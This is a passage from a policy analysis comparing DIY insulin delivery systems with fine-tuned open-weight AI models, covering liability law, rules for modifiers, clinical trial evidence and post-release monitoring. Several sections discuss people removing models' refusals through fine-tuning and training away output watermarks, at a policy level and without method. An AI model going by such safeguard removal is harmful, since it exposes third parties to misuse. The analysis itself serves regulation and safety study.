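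The word "foresee" could help a modifier who removed gpt-oss's refusals. OpenAI tested hostile fine-tuning before it released the model, so the modifier could argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change and that it therefore wasn't a substantial modification. A court might reply that anyone who publishes a new model has developed a product, whatever they started from.

A modifier who counts as a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. Someone who replaces a pump's battery can plausibly do this, but a fine-tuner will find it much harder because nobody can identify which weights produced a particular answer. It might help to show that the original model gives the same harmful answer to the same request. The Directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely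 and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This should help people harmed by a model they can't inspect.

However, the Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, putting such software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it to the market. The preamble also excludes "mere source code" from the definition of a product. Together, these two provisions seem to protect the volunteers behind AAPS well. A fine-tuner can rely only on the open-source exemption, because weights are closer to a finished program than to source code. That exemption applies only if the model's licence is really free. Some popular models have licences that restrict their use, and it is unclear whether a hobbyist's derivative of such a model would qualify.

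The Directive defines a manufacturer to include someone who makes a product for their own use. This can cover self-builders and hobbyists, but they are liable only if they place the product on the market or put it into service, both of which involve a commercial activity. The table gives the likely position under both laws, inferred from their definitions. Its first column of results covers only the AI Act's model rules and assumes that the change was large enough for those rules to apply.

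| What the modifier does | Provider under the AI Act's model rules? | Liable under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model privately at home | No | No |
| Uploads it for free as a hobby | Only if a regulator sees a commercial activity | Probably not, if the licence is free |
| Uploads it for free as a company promoting its services | Yes | Probably |
| Sells access to it | Yes | Yes |
| Uses it inside a company to serve customers | Yes, if the service depends on it | Possibly |

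Under this Directive, if a business later builds a hobbyist's free model into a product, an injured customer can claim against the business but not against the hobbyist. Gomes lists product liability as the legal remedy when someone deploys a model after removing its safeguards. That is a reasonable expectation for businesses, but product liability offers little remedy against the volunteers who publish many of the derivative models on the hubs.

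### California and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, also uses a computing threshold but counts operations differently. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training of one model into stages.

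The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Someone who fine-tunes a very large model would not seem to qualify just because its original training exceeded that amount. The company with 6 × 10^18 operations would have used about a 17-millionth of it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made fine-tuners responsible as developers if they spent over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a covered model. Neither threshold would cover a person who removes safeguards with little money and computing.

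The UK has no general law on the developers of AI models, but it has drafted a criminal offence for one kind of model. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, would criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs and electronic information that someone has made or adapted for that use. "Adapted" describes fine-tuning well, and "electronic information" should cover a small adapter file as well as a complete model. The offence would apply however much computing the modifier used, and whether they sell the result, give it away or keep it.

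The offence depends on purpose, so it shouldn't catch the developer of a general image model that a criminal could misuse, and it would be hard to commit by accident. But a well-meaning modifier can't legally test whether a model produces these images, because making them is a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests.

The EU has come closer to this approach with a new ban in the Digital Omnibus. According to Mayer Brown, it covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Unlike the British offence, the ban also applies to anyone who places a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such material, even if they meant no harm. An app that removes clothes from photographs is clearly included, but a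 modifier who uploads only the weights could argue that a model is not a system.

Rules about purpose work best when a file exists mainly to serve one plainly criminal purpose. A model without refusals is different because the same copy might help one person write a violent novel and another commit fraud, and its publisher may have intended neither.

### A trigger based on safeguards

Williams and colleagues propose a rule that would apply to this kind of copy. It would cover anyone who intentionally or knowingly makes significant changes to the safeguards of a model that the law already regulates. If the law doesn't regulate the original model, the modifier would have no duties, because the aim is to prevent people from undoing existing protections, not to regulate new kinds of models.

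A backstop also covers modifiers who left the safeguards alone but had other reasons to believe the risk might have become unacceptable. A regulator could list the signs, treating heavy use of computing power as only one of several, alongside others such as an explicit warning from the original developer or a large gain in ability at tasks in a high-risk field.

Modifiers who come under the rule would have to register with an authority and describe the original model, their changes and their plans for the result. They would also have to show that the risk is still acceptable. They could do this by showing that the changes don't affect the original developer's safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release), by adding new safeguards, or by keeping the model in a restricted environment. A security company that removes a model's refusals to test its own network could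 probably keep the model restricted, but someone who wants to publish the weights would find that almost impossible.

The number of registrations might be manageable. The repositories that 10a Labs linked to removing safeguards make up well under 1% of the public models on Hugging Face, and many of the original models would presumably be too weak for the law to cover. Enforcement is more doubtful. People who remove safeguards to commit crimes are unlikely to register, and Williams and colleagues concede that small developers may lack the money to comply or may decide that nobody is likely to check. They also worry that costs would drive start-ups out, and that safety cases would get worse if many inexperienced people had to write them.

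The word "knowingly" is the weakest part of the proposal. It rightly spares people who weaken a model's refusals by accident, but it also lets modifiers plead ignorance if they never test the new model, while those who test it and find the damage then know about it. The rule might therefore discourage the test that ordinary modifiers most need to run. The backstop doesn't fully solve this, because a modifier who hasn't tested may have no other reason to suspect a problem. It would be fairer to require a short standard test before anyone publishes a derivative of a regulated model, provided that somebody supplied the test for free.

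Williams and colleagues want governments to wait before introducing the rule. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance, then placing duties on the original developers, and adding rules for modifiers only if modified models go on to cause enough harm.

### Duties on original developers, or ordinary liability

Original developers are fewer, richer and better informed than the people who modify their models, which is a strong argument for placing legal duties on them first. Williams and colleagues would require them to cover likely modifications in their risk assessments and identify which ones could make the risk unacceptable. Developers could also leave a margin for later improvements when they measure a model's abilities, and tell modifiers which changes to avoid. Several large developers already do some of this.

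The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are, monitor their fine-tuning and refuse certain data. Williams and colleagues admit that many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model has to do nearly all of its safety work before release, by running worst-case tests and selecting training data carefully. If it finds an unacceptable risk that it can't remove, its only remaining option is not to publish the weights.

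This worries people who value open models. Gomes argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes users towards foreign providers and informal channels that nobody can audit. Countries without large data centres would lose one of their few ways to adapt advanced AI to their own needs. Gomes would prefer controls built into chips, which could record training runs and limit the computing available to unverified ones. But Gomes also notes that removing safeguards takes a negligible amount of computing. A limit high enough to permit ordinary work would also permit the removal of safeguards, and many people already own chips without these controls.

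If only original developers had duties, a regulator would also have no power over a modifier who had clearly made a model dangerous. Williams and colleagues add that a company could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that its main business is not allowed to do. A developer with too much responsibility for other people's changes might forbid all modification, which would strengthen the largest companies.

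The founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that duties should fall to whoever controls each decision. Model creators would be responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system may do, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay mentions that another team might fine-tune the weights, but its final list of duties has no separate entry for that team. Under the essay's principle, fine-tuners should have their own entry, because they choose the new data and decide whether to test the result before anyone else uses it.

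Governments could also leave modifiers to tort law, which includes the rules on negligence. Legislators then wouldn't have to guess in advance which modifications are dangerous, and careful modifiers would pay little, since liability arises only after harm. Williams and colleagues think the risks from a modification may be easier to foresee than those from a general model, at least when the modifier works in a specific field. Official guidance could influence what courts regard as reasonable care, and legislators could help claimants by presuming that the modifier was responsible.

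But tort law works slowly, and suing an anonymous account on a model hub is unlikely to get an injured person any compensation. The claimant also has to discover that a modified model was involved. As of 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and thought the difficulty of proving a causal link might be one reason. News reports usually describe what a person did with an AI system, but seldom which model it used or whether anyone had modified it.

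## How safety is learned when no manufacturer keeps the record

The manufacturer of an approved insulin system must collect reports of injuries and malfunctions, look for patterns in them and act on what it finds. Nobody has this duty for a DIY insulin system as a whole, and hardly anyone has it for a derivative AI model. Researchers and users have supplied some of the missing evidence for DIY systems, which is good on average glucose levels but poor on rare accidents. The evidence on derivative models comes mostly from laboratory tests, with very little from actual use.

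### What the clinical studies measured

The best evidence on DIY systems is the randomised trial CREATE, reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). The trial assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70 either to a modified version of AndroidAPS or to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. At 24 weeks, the AndroidAPS group spent 3 hours and 21 minutes more per day in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL than the other group. Dana Lewis of OpenAPS co-wrote the paper, but random assignment and automatic sensor readings make it hard for an author's hopes to affect this result.

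In a smaller randomised crossover trial, 20 adults each spent four weeks on AndroidAPS and four on a conventional pump. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, note that the glucose results resembled those of approved systems. De Bock also worked on CREATE. The conventional treatment didn't include a glucose sensor, so part of the gain with AndroidAPS may have come from seeing the readings rather than from the dosing program.

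Three other studies followed people who were already starting DIY systems. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) tracked the 558 new Loop users mentioned earlier, all in the US, for six months without giving them guidance or technical support. Some of its authors worked at Tidepool, which planned to use the data to get its own version of Loop cleared. *Long-term improvements in glycemia and user-reported outcomes* (Liarakos, Crabtree and colleagues, 2025) used the clinic records of 81 adults in the UK. *Improved Glycemia and Quality of Life With Open-Source AID* (Alqahtani, Khan and colleagues) reports on patients of its authors' own clinic in Vancouver, which has offered DIY software with clinical support since 2020.

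A severe low in the table is an episode of low glucose in which the person needed someone else's help.

| Study | People and duration | Time in target range | Severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE (randomised) | 97 people, 24 weeks | 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS, 57.7% to 54.5% with an ordinary pump | None |
| Crossover trial (randomised) | 20 adults, 4 weeks on each treatment | 76.6% with AndroidAPS, 58.0% with a conventional pump | None |
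| Loop study (before and after) | 558 people, 6 months | 67% to 73% | 51, in 35 people |
| UK clinics (before and after) | 81 adults, 1.7 years on average | 78.6% at follow-up, with too few earlier readings to compare | 3, in 2 of the 60 people with records |
| Vancouver clinic (before and after) | 1,442 people, 1,840 patient-years in total | 58% to 70% in adults and 52% to 62% in children after a year | 14 |

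The two trials and the Loop study recorded no confirmed ketoacidosis, while the Vancouver clinic recorded four episodes and no deaths. In the UK group, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell from 7.3% to 6.5%. These results are strong evidence that DIY systems improve glucose control for the people who use them.

These studies are much less informative about rare accidents. In CREATE, 44 people used AndroidAPS for 24 weeks, or about 20 person-years, with no severe lows. When no events occur in a study, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the person-years, at 95% confidence, which for CREATE is 15 severe lows per 100 person-years. In *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), adults using Control-IQ, an approved dosing program, reported just under 10. CREATE therefore couldn't show whether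 AndroidAPS causes more or fewer severe lows than an approved system. By the same calculation, although no one died in Vancouver, the true death rate could be up to 1.6 per 1,000 patient-years.

How researchers ask about accidents also greatly affects the numbers. The Loop study found 18.7 severe lows per 100 person-years, about 25 times the rate in Vancouver, although most of the Vancouver patients also used Loop. Clinical support may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. Lum and colleagues messaged every participant each week to ask about problems, and they suggest that this may be one reason their rate was higher than in studies of other automated systems.

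The Loop study's most striking safety result needs similar caution. Participants recalled severe lows at a rate of 181 per 100 person-years in the three months before the study, nearly ten times the rate afterwards. The researchers reviewed the later events against a strict definition but relied on memory for the earlier ones, and 29 of the 545 people who answered accounted for about two-thirds of the earlier events. Some people may also have tried Loop because they had just had a few bad months, and they might have improved anyway. The sensors recorded a far smaller change, with the median time spent below 54 mg/dL falling from 0.40% before Loop to 0.36% during the study, although a median can hide a large improvement in a few people at high risk.

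### Who takes part and who helps them

People who are already managing their diabetes well are more likely to build a DIY system, and more likely to join a study of one. Participants in the Loop study had an average HbA1c of 6.8% before they started, already better than the common target of 7%, and 70% of those who gave their household income had at least $100,000 a year. People who were struggling may also be missing from the data. Of the 799 who enrolled, 241 didn't qualify for the analysis, nearly all because they had supplied too little data or none, and another 77 stopped sending Loop data during the six months. Of those 77, 15 said they had given up Loop, and nobody knows what happened to the other 62.

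The UK study lost information more directly. Three people had stopped using their systems by follow-up, and only one explained why, saying that interference from an app had caused the system to deliver too much insulin. This didn't lead to a severe low or a hospital visit. The 81 people in the main analysis had all kept using their systems, so its glucose averages leave out the one person known to have quit over a dosing fault. Liarakos and colleagues also list under-reporting of adverse events as a limitation.

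The Vancouver patients started with worse control than the Loop participants and improved more, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to enthusiasts with excellent glucose levels. However, the Vancouver patients had the support of an experienced clinic. The Loop participants had no support from the study, but they were unusually capable. The evidence lacks a study of people with ordinary skills and ordinary glucose control who build a system without professional help, and such a study would be difficult to run ethically.

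Trials remove even more of the do-it-yourself element. In CREATE, the researchers chose the pump, the sensor and the software version, and the pump was a preproduction model that a self-builder couldn't have bought. Wilkinson and de Bock warn against applying the crossover results directly to everyday life, because a clinical team monitored the participants closely. A trial like this tests the dosing algorithm well, but it can't show what happens when someone compiles the wrong version, copies a friend's settings, connects a ten-year-old pump or ignores an update for a year.

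Trials do detect some everyday faults. Two people in the AndroidAPS group left CREATE because of connection problems. In the Loop study, connection and communication faults were the most common problem, at 27% of all reported issues, and damaged or failed hardware made up another 10%. These faults are more often annoying than dangerous, because a pump that loses contact returns to its normal schedule.

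### The overdose of 2019

On 17 May 2019, the FDA warned patients and health professionals against unauthorised diabetes devices, including self-built combinations. It had received one report of a serious injury. The patient had used an illegally marketed glucose monitoring system with an unauthorised dosing system and needed medical attention for an insulin overdose. Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019) reports that the patient nearly died.

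The sensor was an authorised product. The unauthorised part was the algorithm that turned its electrical signal into a glucose value, according to *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* (Mulero, 2019). The dosing system repeatedly received values that were too high and gave too much insulin. This is the dangerous case from the earlier worked example, in which a sensor stays wrong in the same direction for hours. But the FDA could not tell whether the values were wrong from the start or the dosing software had malfunctioned and misread the signal.

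The OpenAPS developers knew even less. They said that the patient lived outside the US and had used Abbott's FreeStyle Libre sensor with an add-on reader called MiaoMiao. The dosing system was unspecified, as was the version of the OpenAPS algorithm it ran. The developers had tried and failed to learn more, and the FDA declined to discuss specific products with Mulero.

The missing details mattered to other users. If the reader had caused the overdose, everyone who used it for automatic dosing needed to know, whichever program they ran. If the software had caused it, the volunteers needed to find the bug and warn people to update. A third possibility is that both worked as designed and the patient had set the dose limits too high. Among the UK users whose sensors Liarakos and colleagues could identify, 22 of 49 had the same combination of FreeStyle Libre and MiaoMiao, the most common choice.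 None of them could have told from the warning whether their own system had the same fault.

The dosing program's log might have settled the question, because it records the glucose values the program received and the reasons for each change in dose. But somebody would have had to save the log, note the software version and give both to people who could interpret them. James and colleagues recommend that hospitals preserve this kind of information when they admit a patient with an automated system. This is probably their most useful suggestion for volunteer projects, and it takes almost no effort.

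No regulator seems to have issued a comparable warning about a particular DIY overdose since then. That is only mildly reassuring, because later studies include serious events but give mostly numbers. Lum and colleagues attributed one of the 51 severe lows in their study to Loop, but said only that it didn't involve a seizure or loss of consciousness, which wouldn't help another user avoid the same accident. The FDA encourages patients and professionals to report problems through its MedWatch programme, but a doctor can report a problem with a DIY system only if the patient mentions it. Wilkinson and de Bock cite a survey in which 9% of health professionals said they would raise the subject of DIY systems with a patient, although 47% would consider using one themselves if they had type 1 diabetes.

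A manufacturer can investigate adverse events more thoroughly than a volunteer project can. In the Control-IQ study, researchers excluded adverse events reported in 1,194 of the monthly surveys. They had checked the reports against device data, follow-up contacts and records from a call centre, which no volunteer project has. They concluded that the events weren't serious enough to count or that there was no evidence of them. But excluding that many reports has a large influence on the final rate, so this power can also make a product look safer.

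The public record for approved systems is not very good either. *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas* examined reports on four approved devices in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, from 2016 to September 2023. It estimated how often problems occurred by assuming that only one in a hundred reached the database. The number of people using each device was also uncertain because sales figures are confidential. The estimate of Loop's user base has a similar weakness. It came from orders for the RileyLink, a small radio device that connects an iPhone to a pump, and Lum and colleagues give it as "up to 9000" in one place and "at least 9000" in another. The main difference is that the manufacturer of an approved system knows its own sales and has a legal duty to investigate problems.

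### Is the patient the main threat?

James and colleagues argue that the greatest threat to a DIY system is its well-meaning user. The manufacturer of an approved system manages its security and updates. In a DIY system, the patient who uses it also integrates its parts, administers its security and looks after its data. A mistake in any of these roles, such as a badly configured update, a change to the algorithm or a patch installed too late, could disable the system or make it unsafe even if nobody attacks it. They call this the "user-as-accidental-threat" paradox and consider it a matter of "structural inevitability".

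Patients could plausibly endanger themselves, since they can enter wrong settings or remove the limits. But James and colleagues call the patient the *primary* threat without data on how often things go wrong and why. They describe their work as a position paper and acknowledge that they had to extrapolate from security research on other medical devices because so few studies have looked at actual incidents.

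The public incidents fit the claim only loosely. In the 2019 incident, the patient had combined parts that nobody had tested together, which supports James and colleagues, but the fault lay in the reader's algorithm, the dosing software or possibly the settings. The UK user received extra insulin because of app interference. Most of the problems in the Loop study involved connections and hardware. Users of approved systems also make dangerous mistakes. James and colleagues give the example of people who get more insulin by entering meals they haven't eaten. Nobody has measured how much worse user error is without a manufacturer.

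Other trials besides CREATE and the crossover trial also contradict James and colleagues' claim that DIY systems have had none. *Safety and glycemic outcomes of do-it-yourself AndroidAPS* (Gawrecki, Zozulinska-Ziolkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports a 12-week trial with safety as its main outcome. Lal and colleagues describe a trial of 16 adolescents at a residential camp and another in which 32 adults replaced carbohydrate counting with a standard meal entry. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues assigned some adults to stop announcing meals for 12 weeks. Lal and colleagues report that these adults spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 69% for those who kept announcing meals.

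The claim was closer to the truth a few years ago. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* (Morrison, Chong and colleagues, 2022) found 62 relevant studies and abstracts in the literature to the end of 2021, none of them randomised. Six of the cohort studies identified other factors that might explain their results, but none adjusted for them.

Still, the newer trials don't refute the argument about users, because researchers took over most of the jobs that James and colleagues worry about. At the adolescents' camp, they even locked the app. The observational studies are a better test because their participants used real DIY systems, and those studies did not find widespread injuries from bad updates or careless code changes. That is encouraging but far from conclusive, because so many people were missing from the follow-up and there was so little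 detail about each event.

In 2019 the FDA received an incident report and acted on it, so "no incident reporting", which James and colleagues also list for DIY systems, isn't quite right either. The failure was that the details never reached the volunteers who maintained the software. The OpenAPS developers could only ask for them, whereas a manufacturer would have had a legal right and duty to pursue the matter.

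### After someone downloads a derivative model

Modifiers usually write the model card when they upload a model, before anyone else has used it. Many derivative models have no card or an inaccurate one, and even a perfect card describes only what the modifier expected and measured, not what later happened to users. The hub's download count is the main public sign of use, but it doesn't show whether someone tried the model once or a company runs it all day.

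Modifiers' tests can also miss safety problems. Someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts will probably test it on contracts, but laboratory studies have found that harmless training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests on unrelated subjects. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods or tools. Most fine-tuning would count as such a change, so most modifiers would have to test again.

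Neither the original developer nor a regulator can watch what happens after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can look for patterns of abuse, though it sees little of what customers do with the answers. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine or a rented server and sends nothing back to its developer. Regulators mostly depend on reports from providers. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models and of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but they can't report incidents they don't know about.

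The output is also hard to trace. A company that runs a closed model can add watermarks or other labels to what the model generates. Tse and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can run it without labelling or train the labels away. An investigator may then be unable to tell which model produced a fraudulent email or a fake photograph.

These obstacles help explain why Williams and colleagues found so few verifiable cases of harm from modified models in 2025. Their nearest examples were deepfakes. Modifications to Stable Diffusion, an open image model, had helped people make more realistic ones, and journalists had reported on deepfakes used for disinformation and for pornography without the subject's consent. Williams and colleagues thought it plausible that modified models had produced some of these, but couldn't confirm it in any particular case. They expected more such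 harm as more people modified models.

The situation looked much the same in late 2026. Tse and colleagues still describe the monitoring of open-weight models after release as "methodologically underdeveloped" and say that developers admit this. Their account of the risks relies on laboratory research and general assessments, and includes no injury or loss traced to a particular derivative. Open-weight models have become much more capable since 2025, so the lack of documented cases is less reassuring than it was then. It is not proof of hidden harm either. Most derivatives have few users and ordinary purposes, and quite possibly most have never hurt anybody.

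Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect ways to learn more. Developers can study abuse of similar closed models, where they can see the requests, and infer what people may be doing with open ones. Researchers can test derivatives published on hubs, and developers can share warnings about incidents. Developers may also be able to build a "fingerprint" into the original weights that survives in later versions, though it is harder to preserve when anyone can change the model. Testing popular derivatives seems the most practical of these, because about half the models on Hugging Face are hardly used and a small team could concentrate on the rest. Testing would find dangerous models, but it wouldn't show whether one had harmed anyone.

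### Tracing one accident

The table compares what an investigator would face after a single serious incident. It is an inference from the evidence above, and individual cases could differ.

| Question | DIY insulin system | Derivative model |
|---|---|---|
| Was the product involved? | The patient or family usually knows | The injured person may not know that anyone used AI |
| Which version was it? | The phone has it, if someone looks before the next update | The user may have kept the file, or may have used a service that doesn't name its model |
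| What else could explain the harm? | Illness, exercise, a wrong meal entry, a faulty sensor | The user's own intentions, other sources of information, a fault in the original model |
| Can anyone repeat what happened? | The calculation, from the log, but not the body's response | Yes, with the same file, request and settings |
| Who has to report it? | Device companies, for their own pumps and sensors | Providers of certain models and systems |

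An investigator who has a derivative model's file and the original request can send that request to both the derivative and its parent hundreds of times and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a patient. If only the derivative gives the harmful answer, the modification is the likely cause. But the investigator needs the exact file and request, and people who run models at home have no obligation to keep either.

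### Who notices a fault

A self-builder's glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day. The Loop study collected an average of 3,815 hours of sensor data per participant, or more than 25 million readings in total at that rate. A person whose new settings are too aggressive will often see the effect the same night. They have good reason to check the readings, as does a parent woken by an alarm.

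This constant feedback works well for common problems that develop gradually but is less helpful for rare ones. Lum and colleagues could use those 25 million readings to measure the improvement in time in range to within about one percentage point, but they still had to ask people each week whether anything serious had happened. If the sensor is wrong, as it may have been in 2019, the patient and the program both rely on a false reading. People have to pool their experience to discover a fault that affects one user in a thousand, and the DIY projects do this informally and with incomplete data.

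A modifier gets no safety data unless they generate it. Users may leave complaints on the hub, but these will mostly concern crashes, poor answers and refusals. Someone who asks a model for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to complain. A pupil who gets bad advice from a fine-tuned tutor may not realise it, and the company may never hear about the conversation. The modifier might keep believing the model is safe for as long as it remains online, without having been obviously careless.

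The closest substitute for a sensor is to repeat the before-and-after tests described earlier with every new version. This would catch some of the damage before release. Like finger-prick tests rather than a continuous monitor, it would give only occasional readings, and only of what the modifier thought to test. To learn about harm in use, the modifier would have to contact users regularly, as the Loop researchers did. Their participants completed a median of 89% of the weekly surveys, but people who download a free model anonymously are unlikely to respond nearly as often.

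## Who is exposed to harm and who agreed to it

When a DIY insulin system gives too much insulin, the person who ends up in hospital is usually the one who built it. That person has spent weeks setting it up, knows that no regulator has approved it, and would face the dangers of type 1 diabetes under any treatment. The case for tolerating these systems rests mostly on those facts. Only some fine-tuned AI models confine the risk to people who knowingly accepted it, and others could harm people who neither built the model nor agreed to its use.

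### Autonomy and harm reduction

Diabetes Canada's 2023 position statement repeats a point from a 2020 workshop that type 1 diabetes is already a do-it-yourself condition. Every treatment, approved or not, leaves the patient to make risky decisions in real time. Someone who injects insulin by hand can misjudge the dose at any meal, yet nobody proposes banning manual injection. On this view, a competent adult who uses a program to automate some of those decisions is making the kind of choice that patients make all day.

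Braune, Lal and colleagues (2022) defend a similar position in an international consensus statement, which they wrote with 44 health professionals and four lawyers from more than 20 countries. Their condition is that the user must thoroughly understand the system's risks and benefits. They think public code helps with this, because a doctor can explain how the system doses. They also weigh any danger from the system against the danger of diabetes.

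A doctor who considers DIY systems a mistake can still accept the harm-reduction argument that turning users away from a clinic would leave them with the same system and less supervision. Diabetes Australia's *People with type 1 diabetes and Do It Yourself (DIY) technology solutions* calls the systems "highly experimental" and does not endorse them, but accepts that nobody can stop people from finding the instructions online.

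*Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) describes a patient in Alberta who, after four years on a waiting list for a publicly funded pump, told a pharmacist they had known since childhood that they were about to start using a DIY system. The patient's endocrinologist supported the plan, but the pharmacist refused to fill the insulin prescription, citing liability, and informed the diabetes clinic. The patient had only the insulin left in the pump, which put them at risk of ketoacidosis. They got a new prescription from their family doctor, returned to the same pharmacy and said they wouldn't be using the system after all. They no longer volunteer information about the system to any pharmacist.

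This case shows how a refusal meant to avoid responsibility can create a new danger and leave a false medical record. But Elezzabi heard only the patient's side, and we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

The autonomy argument doesn't justify risks to people who didn't choose them. The harm reduction argument depends on the patient building the system anyway, so it would be weaker if professional support led people to build one when they would otherwise have used an approved system. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happens.

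### Children, other road users and unequal skill

At least one in five users is 19 or younger, according to Braune and colleagues. Some are teenagers who could build the system themselves, and others are too young to know what insulin is. Parents have understandable reasons for using these systems with their children. Children's insulin needs change often, some approved systems exclude the youngest, and a parent who can watch and control the system from another room may sleep through the night.

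A small child can't consent, so parents have to justify using a DIY system by the child's interests. Dickson and colleagues explain that a British court would weigh medical and non-medical benefits, the family's views and the child's wider welfare. In *Glass v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that parents make treatment decisions for dependent children, and that a court decides if they and the doctors can't agree. No court has decided whether a DIY insulin system falls within parents' discretion. Parents can fairly point out that they already choose their child's insulin doses and that the disease is dangerous with or without a DIY system. But when they get a setting wrong, it is the child who has low blood sugar. Braune and colleagues therefore ask parents to involve the child and seek the child's agreement.

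DIY systems can also involve people other than the user. Diabetes Canada gives a fictional but "realistic" example of an eight-year-old whose school won't help with insulin at lunchtime. His parents build a system they can control remotely, and they text the staff in urgent cases. His time in range rises from 56% to 67%. The teacher who gets the text never agreed to help with an unapproved device, though the alternative was for a parent to give up work or pay for an aide. In pregnancy, the fetus shares the risk. Diabetes Canada notes that DIY systems allow the lower glucose targets that pregnancy requires, while the approved systems in Canada did not. However, the published evidence consisted of small case series and case reports.

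A driver with low glucose can hurt strangers. The review *Driving and diabetes* concludes that low glucose undoubtedly causes road accidents, some fatal, although researchers still dispute the size of the effect. US studies found that drivers with diabetes had a crash risk about 28% higher than other drivers, while studies elsewhere found no significant difference, according to *Driving-Related Glucose Monitoring Practices Among Insulin-Treated Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*. These figures cover diabetes in general, and there seem to be none for users of DIY systems.

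A DIY system adds to the risk for other road users if it causes more episodes of low glucose while driving than the treatment the driver would otherwise use. Diabetes Canada reports that DIY users didn't spend more time with low glucose even though their average glucose fell, so the systems may make the roads slightly safer. Many governments also restrict the driving licences of people with diabetes. This is a sensible way to protect third parties because it limits the dangerous activity and leaves patients free to choose their treatment.

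Consent also means less when the user doesn't understand the system. Braune and colleagues note that some people ask a friend, an experienced user or a doctor to build the system for them, sometimes remotely. This gets them past the hardest stage, but they may know less about the risk they have accepted. Diabetes Canada advises against letting a clinic do the first build, because the user may be unable to fix the system later.

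Yet Diabetes Canada warns clinicians not to decide in advance who is capable. It cites interviews with professionals who had supported patients on a commercial closed-loop system for six months. They said educated, technically confident patients tended to interfere with the system, while those expected to struggle seemed to benefit more because they left it alone. This is a good reason to offer automated dosing widely, but it is weaker evidence about DIY systems, because a commercial system comes with training and a helpline, and the patient doesn't have to maintain the software.

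Money can limit the choice too. Another of Diabetes Canada's fictional patients would have to pay about $4,000 towards a new pump, but spends $150 on a DIY system because a friend gives her an old pump. She accepts the risk knowingly, but she might not if the approved system cost the same. Free software doesn't remove this kind of inequality. Jansky, Hendl and Nocanda, in *Patient‐led innovation and global health justice*, argue that patient-led projects need a deliberate strategy to reach the people health systems serve worst.

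### Responsibility without control

James and colleagues describe the clinician's position as "responsibility without control". A diabetes doctor prescribes the insulin and often the pump, reviews the glucose data and treats the patient when something goes wrong. But the patient decides which version of the program to run and when to update it, and the doctor may have no reliable way to find out what changed before a problem. The doctor may expose the patient to avoidable harm by withdrawing, or appear to endorse an unapproved device by helping. Diabetes Canada cites a 2021 survey of 204 Canadian professionals in which 73% were comfortable supporting commercial systems and 22% were comfortable supporting DIY ones.

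Most professional and patient organisations support people who use DIY systems without endorsing the systems themselves. In the UK, Breakthrough T1D UK's *Position statement on type 1 diabetes ‘DIY’ technologies* (2019) and Diabetes UK's *Do it yourself (DIY) closed loop* take this position.

| Guidance | Raising or recommending a DIY system | Care for someone who uses one | Who answers for the system |
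|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes Australia | Professionals cannot recommend it | Must continue | The user |
| Diabetes UK | Professionals cannot recommend it | Should continue | The user |
| Breakthrough T1D UK | The charity cannot endorse it | Should continue, with better legal protection for professionals | The user |
| Diabetes Canada | Professionals should mention it alongside approved systems | Help with settings and follow-up, or a referral | The user, for the hardware and code |
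| International consensus | Professionals may raise it if local law allows, but shouldn't prefer it for everyone | Support, or a referral | The clinic can disclaim responsibility in writing |

The Australian statement is clearly early, since it reports about 100 users in the country and no randomised trials. Its caution made more sense then than it would now. AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers* reports that nine professional organisations, including the International Diabetes Federation, endorsed the 2022 consensus, but that the main Australian bodies did not.

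Diabetes Canada's 2023 statement goes furthest. It tells professionals to discuss both approved and DIY systems with everyone who has type 1 diabetes, and argues that any who refuse support without making an effective referral may be breaking the law. Three of its eight authors had used DIY systems and one of them sat on the board of the Nightscout Foundation, so the statement isn't neutral, but they disclosed this. Rayhan Lal, a lead author of the consensus, made a similar point about referral in Healio's *Consensus group*, saying that professionals "should not turn anyone away" on the ground that nobody will help. James and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 guideline update and describe Canada's policy as steering patients towards approved systems.

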